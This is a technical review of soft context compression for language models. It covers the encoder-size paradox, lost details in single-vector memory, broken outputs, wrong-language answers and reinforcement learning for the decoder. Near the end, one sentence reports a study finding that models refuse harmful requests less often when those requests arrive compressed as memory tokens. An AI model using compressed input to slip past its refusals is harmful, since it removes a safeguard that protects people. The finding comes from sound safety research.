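The overwriting test uses 1,954 texts containing facts that contradict common knowledge, such as a passage in which Einstein was born in France. The possible answers to each question include the one in the text and plausible ones from general knowledge. For the hospital letter, the question might be when the patient takes warfarin, with "in the morning" and "in the evening" among the answers. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model picks the answer from the text.

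The drift test has 20 questions, written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, for each of 1,047 texts. The questions cover the main topic, lists, exact verbs, relations such as cause and contrast, what a pronoun refers to, who did what, and what a qualifier applies to. If the surgeon and nurse were swapped, for example, the answer to "Who asked for the drug?" would be wrong. Answers have to match the exact wording of the text, and some questions have no answer in it.

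The table shows the results at 16x, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | BLEU | Overwriting accuracy | Drift accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
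| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Going from the 3B to the 90B LLaMA encoder raised BLEU from 0.81 to 0.86 but lowered overwriting accuracy from 0.82 to 0.65 and drift accuracy from 0.83 to 0.60. Up to about 4B, a larger encoder does no harm and sometimes helps, and most of the decline comes at 11B and above. At 4x compression, the 90B encoder also had a high BLEU, 0.97, but a drift accuracy of only 0.64, against 0.82 for the 3B encoder. At 64x, the smallest encoders did badly too. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B both scored 0.52 on overwriting, compared with 0.62 for the 4B encoder.

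The 4x result is hard to explain. A BLEU of 0.97 corresponds to roughly one wrong word in eighty, or two or three per segment. Yet on ordinary web text, the 90B encoder's copies led to wrong answers on about eight of twenty drift questions. Part of the explanation is that the two scores come from different texts. BLEU covers a large sample, while the drift test leaves out every text on which all five Qwen encoders averaged more than 0.8 at 16x. CoFiBench's texts are therefore difficult, and its error rates would be too high as estimates for typical ones. It also doesn't include scores for the same questions on the original text, which would show how many of the errors come from the questions themselves.

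The study's tests on ordinary tasks do include baselines with the full context and with none, and the results support the main finding. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the model scored 33.26 F1 with the full text and 9.11 without it. At 4x compression, the score fell steadily as encoder size increased, from 24.14 with the 0.6B encoder to 14.55 with the 32B encoder. The smallest encoder kept 62% of the text's benefit, and the largest kept 23%. When the encoders compressed worked examples for five reasoning tasks, accuracy was 65.2% with the 0.6B encoder and 60.9% with the 32B encoder. Accuracy was 70.4% with uncompressed examples and 50.0% with none.

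### Effective rank and conditional entropy

*When Less is More* explains the two failures with two measurements of the memory. For knowledge overwriting, it uses effective rank, which indicates how many different directions the memory vectors use. The vectors from many texts are the rows of a matrix. A standard decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value σ, which measures how strongly the vectors use that direction. The effective rank is

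erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

With two equally strong directions, the effective rank is 2. With singular values of 9 and 1, it is 1.38, because the second direction is much weaker. In the experiments, the effective rank rose with encoder size, from 857 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1,169 for Qwen3-32B. The proposed explanation is that a larger encoder spreads a text over a wider range of related meanings. "In the evening" is then close enough to the stored fact to be a plausible alternative to "in the morning", and the decoder's prior knowledge makes it more likely.

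For semantic drift, the study uses conditional entropy, which measures how undecided the decoder is about the next word, given the memory and the correct preceding words:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

If the memory leads the decoder to give "surgeon" a probability of 0.95 and "nurse" 0.05 after "The", the entropy is 0.20. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, and the decoder could easily start the sentence with the wrong person. The largest encoders left more entropy than the mid-sized ones, and higher entropy went with lower drift accuracy. The study suggests that with a fixed number of memory tokens, a larger encoder captures more of the general meaning but fewer of the details that distinguish one wording from another.

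The study's own results fit the effective-rank explanation poorly. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-4B, effective rank rises by 25%, but overwriting accuracy at 16x stays about the same. From 4B to 32B, effective rank rises by only 10%, but accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The 0.6B encoder's effective rank also can't exceed 1,024, because its vectors have only that many numbers.

A direct intervention gives some support to this explanation. Removing the weakest directions from the 8B encoder's memory raised overwriting accuracy on one of the two datasets from 0.893 to 0.910, and drift accuracy on web text from 0.729 to 0.745. The 4B encoder scored 0.941 and 0.823, so the removal closed about a third of the gap in overwriting accuracy and about a sixth of the gap in drift accuracy. Removing more directions made all the results worse.

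Entropy has a different weakness, because it measures how sure the decoder is, not whether it is right. If the decoder gave 0.95 to "nurse" and 0.05 to "surgeon", the entropy would again be 0.20, and the sentence would almost certainly come out wrong. On web text at 16x, accuracy on questions about the main topic fell from 0.82 with the 4B encoder to 0.60 with the 32B one, almost as much as on questions about who did what (0.87 to 0.61). If large encoders kept the general meaning and lost the details, accuracy on the main topic should have held up. *When Less is More* presents the two measurements as diagnostic, not as a complete causal account.

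### Is the encoder's size really the cause?

The frozen decoder is an obvious suspect, since a small decoder might not be able to read what a large encoder writes. The study tested this at 16x by pairing Qwen3 encoders with frozen Qwen3 decoders of two sizes:

| Encoder size | Decoder size | Overwriting (two datasets) | Drift (two datasets) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 0.66, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.77 | 0.79 |
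| 8B | 4B | 0.62, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 32B | 4B | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.52, 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 32B | 32B | 0.63, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.86 |

Pairing the 32B encoder with a 32B decoder improved every measure, but the pair still did worse than two 4B models on all four fidelity scores, so decoder size is not the main cause. The test doesn't rule out freezing the decoder as a cause, and both Li and colleagues and Louis and colleagues got much better results when they trained the decoder too.

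The study also varied the balance between the reconstruction and continuation losses, to check whether large encoders just need a different mix. An even split worked best overall, and *When Less is More* concludes that the mix doesn't explain the paradox. But this test covered only the 0.6B and 4B encoders, neither of which has the problem, so a 32B or 90B encoder might still do better with more weight on reconstruction.

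The learning rate may also have harmed the largest encoders most. Larger models usually need lower rates, but every encoder trained at the same peak rate of 0.0001, which is higher than the 0.00006 that Li and colleagues used for a 0.6B encoder. A change in model type may also have contributed to the sharp drop in the LLaMA family, because the 11B and 90B models are image-and-text models with the image part removed, unlike the 1B and 3B models. Model type is a partial explanation at most, since the Qwen family has no such change and shows a similar decline.

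*When Less is More* cites three earlier papers that found larger encoders better, including Dai and colleagues' paper on PCC. Li and colleagues scaled the encoder and decoder separately and found that a larger decoder lowered the pretraining loss more than a larger encoder did, though results on tasks were mixed. These findings don't directly contradict the paradox, because a larger encoder can lower the loss and still change more facts.

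Deng and colleagues trained a 3B model as well as their 8B one, and each model did both the compressing and the reading. At 4x, the 3B model lost more than the 8B model on questions about retrieved passages (3.1 points against 1.2) but less on exact recall (40.3 against 53.3). Serra Ortega and colleagues found that Boa's 1.3B and 2.7B encoders, paired with a frozen 4B decoder, performed about as well as Activation Beacon, which uses all 4B parameters to compress. Activation Beacon still did better on questions about long scientific papers, which Serra Ortega and colleagues attribute to Boa's starting model having trained only on texts of up to 2,000 tokens.

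Small encoders are therefore often good enough, and a builder with a frozen decoder should try one with 4B parameters or fewer before a larger one. Showing that size itself makes encoders less faithful would require a test that gives the large encoders their own learning rates and loss weights and also trains the decoder.

### What survives in a single vector

At very high compression ratios, omission is the main problem whatever the encoder's size. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) examined xRAG, which represents a whole passage with one memory token. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the Mistral-7B decoder answered 66.4% of the questions correctly with the full text, 27.6% with no text and 29.7% with the xRAG token. The token kept about 5% of the accuracy gained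 from the text, and about 20% when the input was only the relevant paragraphs.

They also measured grounding, the share of claims in an output that the source supports. A language model split each output into separate claims and checked them against the source, ten sentences at a time. For comparison, they tested LLMLingua, a hard compression method that deletes less informative words.

| Task | Full text | xRAG | LLMLingua |
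|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The summaries are the clearest case of text that reads well but is wrong. About six in ten claims in the xRAG summaries had no support in the paper, yet their BERTScore was 0.803, compared with 0.834 for summaries of the full text. Grounding on TriviaQA barely changed, probably because the decoder can already answer many of the questions without the context. Keeping the compressed context as words, as LLMLingua does, doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Its answers on HotpotQA were less grounded than xRAG's.

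Łajewska and colleagues then asked the decoder to restate the text behind each vector. The restatements usually had the right topic, but on texts that xRAG had not trained on, they contained only 28% of the original names, dates and numbers. They kept places most often (39%) and dates least often (22%). In one example, the original text is about a singer who married the composer Nikos Karvelas in May 1983. The restatement has the right husband and month, but it changes the year to 1985 and adds that he was a lyricist. A vector made from the hospital letter would probably preserve that a patient takes warfarin, but the decoder would have to guess the time of day.

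xRAG's encoder is a search model, trained to recognize documents on similar topics, so it had little reason to store dates. The restatements also varied a lot with the wording of the request, so a detail missing from one of them may still be in the vector.

Łajewska and colleagues improved xRAG by retraining it first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. With one vector per sentence, the share of names, dates and numbers that appeared in the restatements rose from 13% to 50%, and for plain numbers it rose from 9% to 50%. On HotpotQA with only the relevant paragraphs, accuracy reached 46.2%, compared with 37.5% for the original training with one vector for the whole context.

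The answers didn't become reliably more faithful, however. With one vector per sentence, grounding (the share of claims in the answers that the source supports) rose on two of the five tasks and fell on the other three, including HotpotQA, where it went from 0.31 to 0.23. The comparison favors the original training because the scores exclude the empty answers it often produced. Although the decoder could restate half of the names and numbers in texts of this kind, the source supported fewer than a quarter of the claims in its HotpotQA answers.

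## Wrong language, broken fluency and ignored instructions

A reader can tell from the output alone when the decoder writes nothing, repeats itself, answers in the wrong language or ignores the requested format. To notice a wrong dose or a swapped surgeon and nurse, the reader needs the original hospital letter. Software can catch many of the failures that are visible in the output, but there is little data on how often they happen with memory tokens.

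### Six ways an answer can break

Xu and colleagues collected examples from LatentPress. They had trained its adapter on questions about conversations and then tested it on questions about long documents.

| Failure | Decoder and ratio | Correct answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "unanswerable" | Qwen2.5-7B, 8x and 16x | An extension of NetVLAD that adds "Ghost clusters" | "unanswerable" |
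| Stray JSON | Qwen3-8B, 8x | The paper doesn't establish the ground truth | "unanswerable", then the same word again in a JSON object |
| Blank output | Qwen3-8B, 16x | A guest in the home of the Mulvilles | Nothing |
| Repetition loop | Qwen3-8B, 16x | "I have seen the Lord." | "Answer: Answer: Answer:" |
| Leaked reasoning tag | Qwen3-8B, 8x | Watt, one joule per second | Text containing the tag that closes the model's reasoning |
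| Well-formed but wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, 8x and 16x | A guest in the home of the Mulvilles | "Homeless", "Homeless on the streets." |

These are individual cases without rates, so we can't tell from them which failures do the most harm. But Xu and colleagues say the first five become more common as the compression ratio rises. They describe those five as decoding or formatting problems and only the last as a real loss of information.

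The false "unanswerable" doesn't fit that division well, because the same output can have two causes. The memory may have lost the Ghost clusters, in which case declining to answer is the best the decoder can do, or it may still contain them and the decoder failed to use them. Swapping in another paper's memory and comparing the probability of the correct answer could tell the two cases apart.

The question about the Mulvilles appears twice in the table. Qwen3-8B wrote nothing, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the person was homeless. Both answers are useless, but a blank is much less harmful because a program can detect it and retry the question with the full text.

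Training the adapter on document questions instead of conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score at 8x compression from 24.41 to 36.93, above the 30.80 it scored with the full text. The memory can't contain facts that the text lacks, so part of the gain over the full text probably comes from learning to write answers in the style that scores well on the benchmark. But Qwen2.5-14B gained even more from the same change (37.08 to 52.18), and none of the formatting failures in the catalogue come from that model, so better formatting may explain only some of the improvement.

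Scoring can also hide a model's failure to stop after its answer. In the conversation tests, some outputs went on to invent the next turn of the dialogue. Xu and colleagues cut these outputs off where the invented turn began, then scored the rest. This is reasonable for measuring whether the answer is correct, but users would see the invented turn unless the product cut it off too.

### Loops with and without compression

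Gist tokens, which replace an instruction instead of a document, produced some of the same failures. When Mu and colleagues asked the LLaMA-7B gist model for an example of an automatic table of contents in LaTeX, it began correctly and then repeated a heading called "The Basics" for hundreds of tokens. When they asked for the HTML code that adds an image to a page, it returned only a placeholder meaning "no output", while the uncompressed control wrote a usable image tag.

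Mu and colleagues say that the gist models produced more of these runaway outputs and that the control didn't produce them, but their published examples include some from the control. When asked for a pharmacy's to-do list, the uncompressed FLAN-T5-XXL kept repeating an instruction to check for problems with the packaging. When asked for adjectives to describe a company, it alternated between "Tech" and "Startup", while the gist version gave a short, clean list of adjectives. Small models from 2023 often looped, so loops are evidence against compression only if they happen more often than with the full prompt. Mu and colleagues didn't count them. They expect that a better sampling rule for picking each next token would remove most of them.

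*Tiny Transformers Excel at Sentence Compression* (2024) also shows a few loops. Its method compresses single sentences and reconstructs about 97% of the tokens correctly, but many of the wrong tokens are copies of a word from earlier in the sentence. For example, "an annual procession commemorating the image" became "an annual procession procession the image".

### Vectors made only to reproduce a text

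An encoder has to produce its vectors in one pass, and a poor result may only mean that it needs more training. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) used no encoder. They adjusted a single input vector by gradient descent until a frozen model could reproduce a text from it. They began with the first token, added one token at a time, and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce everything within a fixed number of gradient steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,438 tokens on average.

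They then tested such vectors on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt had five worked examples followed by a question. They compressed either the examples alone or both the examples and the question, and used a random vector as a control. The table shows accuracy in percent on 512 questions.

| Model | Full text | Examples compressed | Examples and question compressed | Random vector |
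|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.1 | 56.1 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2 | 21.3 | 4.8 | 27.0 |

Compressing the examples lowered scores by 2 to 15 points. With the question compressed too, Pythia scored 24.8%, while the first three models scored zero because the scoring program couldn't parse any of their answers. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the zeros mean that these models never named an option, rather than that they chose wrong ones.

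The model probably recited the first worked example instead of answering the question, because gradient descent had optimized the vector to make the model write out the prompt from the first word. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When SmolLM2-1.7B wrote freely from a vector that held 32 tokens, it reproduced those tokens before writing new text. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained on reconstruction alone.

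The vector also does harm when the model already has the text. Tarasov and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage. When they added the passage's vector in front of its plain text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%.

To locate the interference, they blocked attention to the vector in some of the model's 32 layers. Blocking it in only the first several layers restored normal HellaSwag accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, changed little. So the amount of attention a memory token receives is a poor predictor of how much damage it does.

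It is less clear that compression hurt fluency. An AI judge rated 16 of SmolLM2's free continuations and found 9 fluent and 8 coherent, although the model had restored the original 32 tokens adequately in 15 cases. No continuations from plain text were rated for comparison, and a small model given 32 tokens from an old book may not write much better without compression.

These vectors are an extreme case, because their training rewarded only copying the text. ICAE and the LCLMs also train on continuation and instructions, and they can answer questions from their memory tokens. The experiment still shows that a model can reconstruct a text perfectly from its vectors and fail completely at everything else.

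### How often the language changes

No published test of memory tokens seems to report how often the decoder answers in the wrong language, and most tests couldn't have found it. Xu and colleagues used only English text, so their catalogue could include an English answer that drifts into another language, but not a Polish or Spanish answer that drifts into English. The LCLMs' published scores also cover only English and code. Mu and colleagues use "Translate this to French" to explain how gist tokens work, but their scores combine all kinds of instructions, and neither of the failure types they describe is a change of language.

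The closest example of compression changing a text's language involves a single character. In *Tiny Transformers Excel at Sentence Compression*, an English sentence about game pieces contained the Chinese character 車, which the reconstruction replaced with the English word "suites". The paper observes that wrong tokens tend to be more common in the language as a whole. A rare foreign word in an English text is therefore at risk of being replaced, but this doesn't show that a whole answer would change language.

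*CompLLM* predicts that a compressor trained only on English will be unable to handle Chinese characters or code, and suggests leaving such input uncompressed, which is possible when the decoder is frozen. That seems sensible, but it addresses only the language of the input. A compressor could handle a Chinese document well and still lose the instruction to answer in Chinese.

Studies of hard compression have covered more languages. *Lost in Compression* (2026) tested such methods in ten languages with 300 questions each, and the scoring program could read every answer from GPT-5.4-mini. However, the questions come from a multiple-choice dataset, and option numbers are the same in every language. *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* (2026) found a larger problem with programming tasks described in several languages. After a hard compressor deleted words from the prompts, a small model's answers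 grew from 359 tokens to 1,026 on average, and total token use more than doubled despite the shorter prompts. The paper's explanation is that the small model depends on English words in the prompt to keep its output on track.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) measured wrong-language rates for a different kind of compression, which shrinks the model's weights instead of its context. The study removed parts of two 30B models and tested them on tasks from a web-hosting company. These models consist largely of "experts", small networks of which only a few are active for each token. Pruning deletes some experts, and merging averages some into others.

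One task asked for a short description of a website's domain name in a given language. The prompt was in English and asked for the description to open with a translation of "This domain is". The table shows what share of Qwen3-30B's non-English answers went wrong.

| Version of Qwen3-30B | English opening, then the right language | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 25% of experts pruned | 11.5% | 0.2% |
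| 50% of experts pruned | 17.0% | 6.7% |
| 25% of experts merged | 39.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% of experts merged | 23.2% | 10.0% |

The typical mistake was mixing languages, as in "This domain adalah", where the model copied the English opening and continued in Indonesian. When the version with 25% of its experts merged kept to the right language, its answers passed the company's quality check 94.4% of the time, almost as often as the original model's (95.8%). Its knowledge of the languages was largely intact, but its choice of language had become unreliable.

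These percentages can't be used as estimates for memory tokens, because removing experts changes the model for every input. The study is useful mainly as an example of how to measure the problem. The second model, Nemotron, answered in the wrong language 14.0% of the time before compression and up to 25.4% after. Without that baseline, readers would attribute to compression mistakes that the model was already making.

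In the same study, merging half of Qwen3-30B's experts raised the share of invalid JSON from 1.1% to 12.2% on a task that required an email template inside JSON. The number of answers that reached the length limit rose from 6 to 215 out of 2,000. On two other tasks, the software allowed only tokens that fit the required JSON structure, and at least 99.9% of the answers were valid. The same restriction would also work with memory tokens, but it can't ensure that the contents of the fields are correct.

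### Why training loss can miss a wrong language

A compressor can have an excellent average loss and still choose the wrong language, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system compresses the instruction "Translate this to French" and leaves the English text to translate as it is. The correct translation has 200 tokens and begins with "Le". These are the decoder's probabilities for the first word:

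| First word | With the full instruction | With the memory token |
|---|---|---|
| "Le" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "The" | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The KL divergence, the measure that distillation minimizes, is large at this position:

0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) = 0.88 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.63

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If the two sets of probabilities match at the other 199 positions, the average is 0.63/200, or about 0.003 nats.

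The other positions can realistically match because, during training, the decoder gets the correct preceding words at each step, whatever it would have written itself. After "Le", the text is already in French, so the decoder hardly needs the instruction to continue in French. In actual use, the decoder continues from its own output. If it always picks the most probable word, it writes "The", and the easiest continuation is then to repeat the English text. The loss at the other 199 positions was therefore measured on French text that the system may never produce.

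The ordinary continuation loss is no more sensitive. It rises by 1.25 nats on the word "Le" but by only 0.006 on average, which would move a perplexity from 5.00 to 5.03 and look like no effect. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, giving a system the memory of a different document changed its average loss by at most 0.01 nats.

Training can still correct this error. The gradient at the first position pushes toward "Le", and if many examples require a change of language, the encoder can learn to preserve the instruction. The trouble comes when such examples are rare. If one training example in fifty asks for a language other than that of its source text, the error adds only about 0.00006 nats to the average loss, and nobody looking at the loss curve will notice whether training has fixed it. Reporting the loss on the first few tokens of each answer separately would help, since the loss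 on the first token in this example is 0.63 nats.

The cramming experiments had a very similar result. Tarasov and colleagues also tried the older method, which works on the whole text at once and may stop before the copy is perfect. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding ones, or about 15 mistakes per text. But when the model had to write the text on its own, only 0.4% of its output matched the original. In all 50 texts, it got the first two tokens wrong, and everything after them diverged from the original.

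Some vectors led Llama-3.1-8B to predict the right token at every position during training, but the model reproduced only 68.5% of the text when it generated freely. Optimization had stopped as soon as the right token was barely ahead of the runner-up. Generation adds up the same numbers in a different order from training, and the rounding differences were sometimes enough to put the runner-up ahead. When Tarasov and colleagues required a clear lead for the right token, the match rose to 97.1%, but each vector then held 1,251 tokens instead of 1,438. Anyone who stores memory tokens and later reads them with different software should therefore test the generated text again.

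A model that starts an answer in the wrong language can still switch to the requested one. In the study of pruned and merged models, most answers that began with "This domain" did so. Whether the model switches probably depends on how strongly the rest of the prompt points to the requested language, and a compressed instruction may no longer point to it clearly enough.

### Language features as a possible mechanism

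Models represent some general properties of a text, including its language, as directions in their internal vectors. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of tools for examining Qwen models, finds these directions by breaking each internal vector down into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Such directions could plausibly explain how compression changes the output language, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation on memory tokens.

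In one of its case studies, a Qwen3 model got an English prompt and unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer. One of the most active features was associated with Chinese text. The Qwen team changed the model's internal vector h during generation to

h′ = h + α × d

where d is the direction of that feature and α is a negative number, so that the change weakens the feature. The Chinese text disappeared, and the answer otherwise stayed as intended. The intervention suggests that the feature helped to cause the mixing and wasn't just a side effect of it, although this is a single example.

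The hypothesis is that compressing context into memory tokens can weaken the feature for the requested language or strengthen the feature for another one. Suppose a long English document contains the sentence "Please reply in Polish". The encoder compresses it and the surrounding English text into one or two vectors. A loss that mostly rewards predicting English words does little to train the encoder to keep the request for Polish distinct. The decoder might then get a strong signal for English and a weak one for Polish, even if it could still reproduce the sentence when prompted to copy the document.

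Older research on translation is consistent with this. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) studied systems in which an encoder passes its vectors to a decoder, as in soft compression. In a plot of the encoder's vectors for translations from French into many languages, the vectors for some target languages were hard to tell apart and overlapped with those for English. Translations into those languages were generally also more likely to come out in the wrong language, usually English. The paper proposes that the encoder failed to pass on a clear signal for the target language. Its systems did not compress anything, so this supports the general idea but not the specific claim about memory tokens.

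One could test the hypothesis by measuring how active each language feature is just before the decoder writes its first word, first with the full text and then with the memory. If the feature for the requested language is weaker with the memory, one could strengthen it by the difference and see whether the answer returns to the right language. If it doesn't, the cause lies elsewhere. For example, the instruction might be missing from the memory.

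### Compressing the document or the instruction

How much these failures matter depends largely on what the system compresses. Most systems compress a document and leave the user's question and instructions as text. If the memory of a hospital letter loses the name of a drug, only answers that involve the drug go wrong. But if a system compresses the instruction "Answer in Polish, in one sentence" and loses the word "Polish", a reader who knows only Polish can't understand any of the answers.

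Instructions also leave less room for approximation. Mu and colleagues asked for a news category from a fixed list of seven, including "Arts & Culture", and the FLAN-T5-XXL gist model answered "Culture". A person would understand this, but a program that accepts only the listed names would reject it. The LLaMA-7B gist model gave the full name, so even a single gist token can preserve the detail.

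How well a compressed instruction works depends on how familiar it is. The table shows how much of the instruction's benefit the gist models kept, measured by ROUGE-L. On this scale, 0% is the score of a model that never got the instruction, and 100% is the score of the uncompressed control.

| Instructions | LLaMA-7B | FLAN-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Already used in training | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| New, but from the same source | 91.0% | 88.6% |
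| New and written by people | 75.4% | 80.9% |

A company that compresses one standing prompt can train and test on that prompt, and judging by the top row, this may work well. The bottom row applies to requests that users type themselves. A model can get a high ROUGE-L without meeting every requirement in the instruction.

Other evidence also indicates that compressing the request is riskier. In the cramming experiment, Llama-3.1-8B still got 48.1% of the exam questions right when the question was plain text, but none when it was compressed. Deng and colleagues' model also did worse when it had probably just compressed the question. Compressing requests can also affect behavior that no instruction mentions. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) found that models refuse harmful requests less often when they receive the requests only as memory tokens.

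Compressing an instruction usually gains too little to justify this risk. Next to a letter of 1,024 tokens, an instruction of 20 tokens takes up only about 2% of the input, so it can stay as plain text. A long conversation is harder to handle if the user wrote "always answer me in German" forty messages ago, because a system that compresses old messages treats that sentence like the rest of the history. LatentPress would keep it, because it leaves all the user's messages uncompressed. A system that compresses everything except the latest message would have to carry the request in its memory tokens, and a benchmark that tests only facts from the conversation would not show whether it had.

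## Getting the decoder to use what the memory holds

A decoder can copy a text almost word for word from its memory tokens and still answer questions about it less accurately than a model that reads the full text. *Bridging the Memorization-Utilization Gap* (Ting, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in one system at 16x compression. After pretraining, its 7B model reproduced texts of up to 2,048 tokens with a ROUGE-1 of 0.98, meaning it recovered nearly every word. After fine-tuning on questions, it answered 75.6% correctly on three datasets, compared with 83.1% for an ordinary model of the same size given the full text.

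If the memory contains the facts, training the decoder to extract them may be enough. If it doesn't, the system has to go back to the original text or a fuller record of it.

### Why copying is easier than answering

When the decoder copies, it writes one token at a time and can attend to each token it has written as ordinary text. To answer directly, it has to find the relevant facts among averaged vectors, separate them from their neighbors and combine them, with much less text to work from. Ting and colleagues think this difference explains the gap.

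One test question asks for the location, relative to Rome, of the city ruled by the father of Ocnus, a figure from Roman mythology. One passage says Ocnus was the son of Manto and Tiberinus, king of Alba Longa, and another places Alba Longa 12 miles southeast of Rome. The fine-tuned 32B model wrote that the father was "Biberon", a king of "Tiber", and concluded that the city was near the river Tiber. "Biberon" looks like a damaged "Tiberinus", so part of the name had probably reached the decoder.

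After reinforcement learning, the model first wrote out the sentence about Ocnus, which put "Alba Longa" into its answer as plain text. It then wrote out the sentence about Alba Longa and gave the right location.

Numbers get mixed up in the same way. Another question asks about matches between the football clubs Rangers and Celtic, of which Rangers had won 159, Celtic had won 152, and 98 were draws. The fine-tuned model gave 152, 59 and 192, out of a total of 409. The total is right, but the three numbers add up to 403. The 152 is Celtic's figure, given for Rangers, and 59 is the last two digits of Rangers' 159, so the decoder seems to have had parts of the answer but combined them wrongly. The model trained with reinforcement learning got all three numbers right.

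### Rewarding correct answers

The system uses one language model as both encoder and decoder. It averages each chunk of 16 tokens into one vector and passes the result through a single matrix. The encoder reads every chunk on its own, which was the worst window size in Li and colleagues' comparison, so the results don't depend on the encoder seeing much context. Training has four steps:

| Step | Tasks | Examples | Weights updated |
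|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, phase 1 | Reconstruction and continuation, plus ordinary text | 320,000 | Everything |
| Pretraining, phase 2 | Continuation, questions, summaries and reconstruction, plus ordinary text | 700,000 | Everything |
| Fine-tuning | Questions about compressed text | 144,000 | Encoder and decoder |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions about compressed text | 60,000 | Decoder |

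Continuation was the hardest task to learn. It became slightly easier when some plain text, usually 16 tokens, came between the memory and the text to predict.

In the last step, the 7B decoder writes 16 different answers to each question, and the 32B decoder writes 8. A separate language model compares each answer with the reference and gives it a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm, DAPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

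advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the algorithm drops the question. It also penalizes answers that approach the limit of 600 tokens, but the reward has no term for quoting.

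This step took 320 of the 428 GPU-hours needed to train the 7B model, and 688 of 1,208 for the 32B model. It also leaves the decoder with different weights from the encoder, so anyone compressing new texts has to keep both sets of weights.

### How much of the gap it closed

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Familiar" means the three datasets used in reinforcement learning, and "new" means five others.

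| Model and ratio | Datasets | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning | Ordinary model, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16x | Familiar | 75.6 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| 7B, 16x | New | 58.5 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| 32B, 16x | Familiar | 81.5 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| 32B, 16x | New | 65.6 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| 7B, 64x | Familiar | 62.7 | 70.7 | 83.1 |
| 7B, 64x | New | 40.4 | 51.1 | 71.9 |

Ting and colleagues computed the memory tokens once, with the fine-tuned encoder, and changed only the decoder afterwards, so the gains can't come from better storage. At 64x compression, the 7B model also gained about 8 points on familiar datasets but stayed 12 points below the full-text score. Ting and colleagues suggest that one vector may not have room for the details of 64 tokens.

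The comparison with the full text is not entirely fair, because the ordinary model had no matching training on these datasets. Reinforcement learning may have made the decoder better at answering such questions, even from plain text. On MuSiQue, the compressed 32B model scored 61.7%, while the full-text model scored 52.3%. Ting and colleagues suggest that compression filters out noise. The extra training is a simpler explanation, and giving a full-text model the same reinforcement learning would test it.

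The averages also hide some large losses. On familiar datasets, the 7B model beat the full text on HotpotQA (80.5 against 76.7) but fell short on Natural Questions (75.6 against 82.3). On SQuAD, which was new to it, it scored 79.8 against 92.3. Ting and colleagues point out that these questions often have several valid answers and that the judge may reject some of them. But the same judge accepted 92.3% of the full-text model's answers, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the gap well.

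The choice of judge doesn't seem to matter much. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead, the 7B model scored 84.1% on familiar datasets, against 86.2% for the full text.

The same training with Llama-3.1-8B gave 84.6%, compared with 85.8% for the full text. PISCO, a compressor by Louis and colleagues, uses the same Llama model and scored 69.3% here, although it had matched the full text in its own evaluation. One likely reason is that PISCO's evaluation used retrieved passages, which don't always contain the answer. Ting and colleagues chose contexts that do, so losing information in compression could lower the score more.

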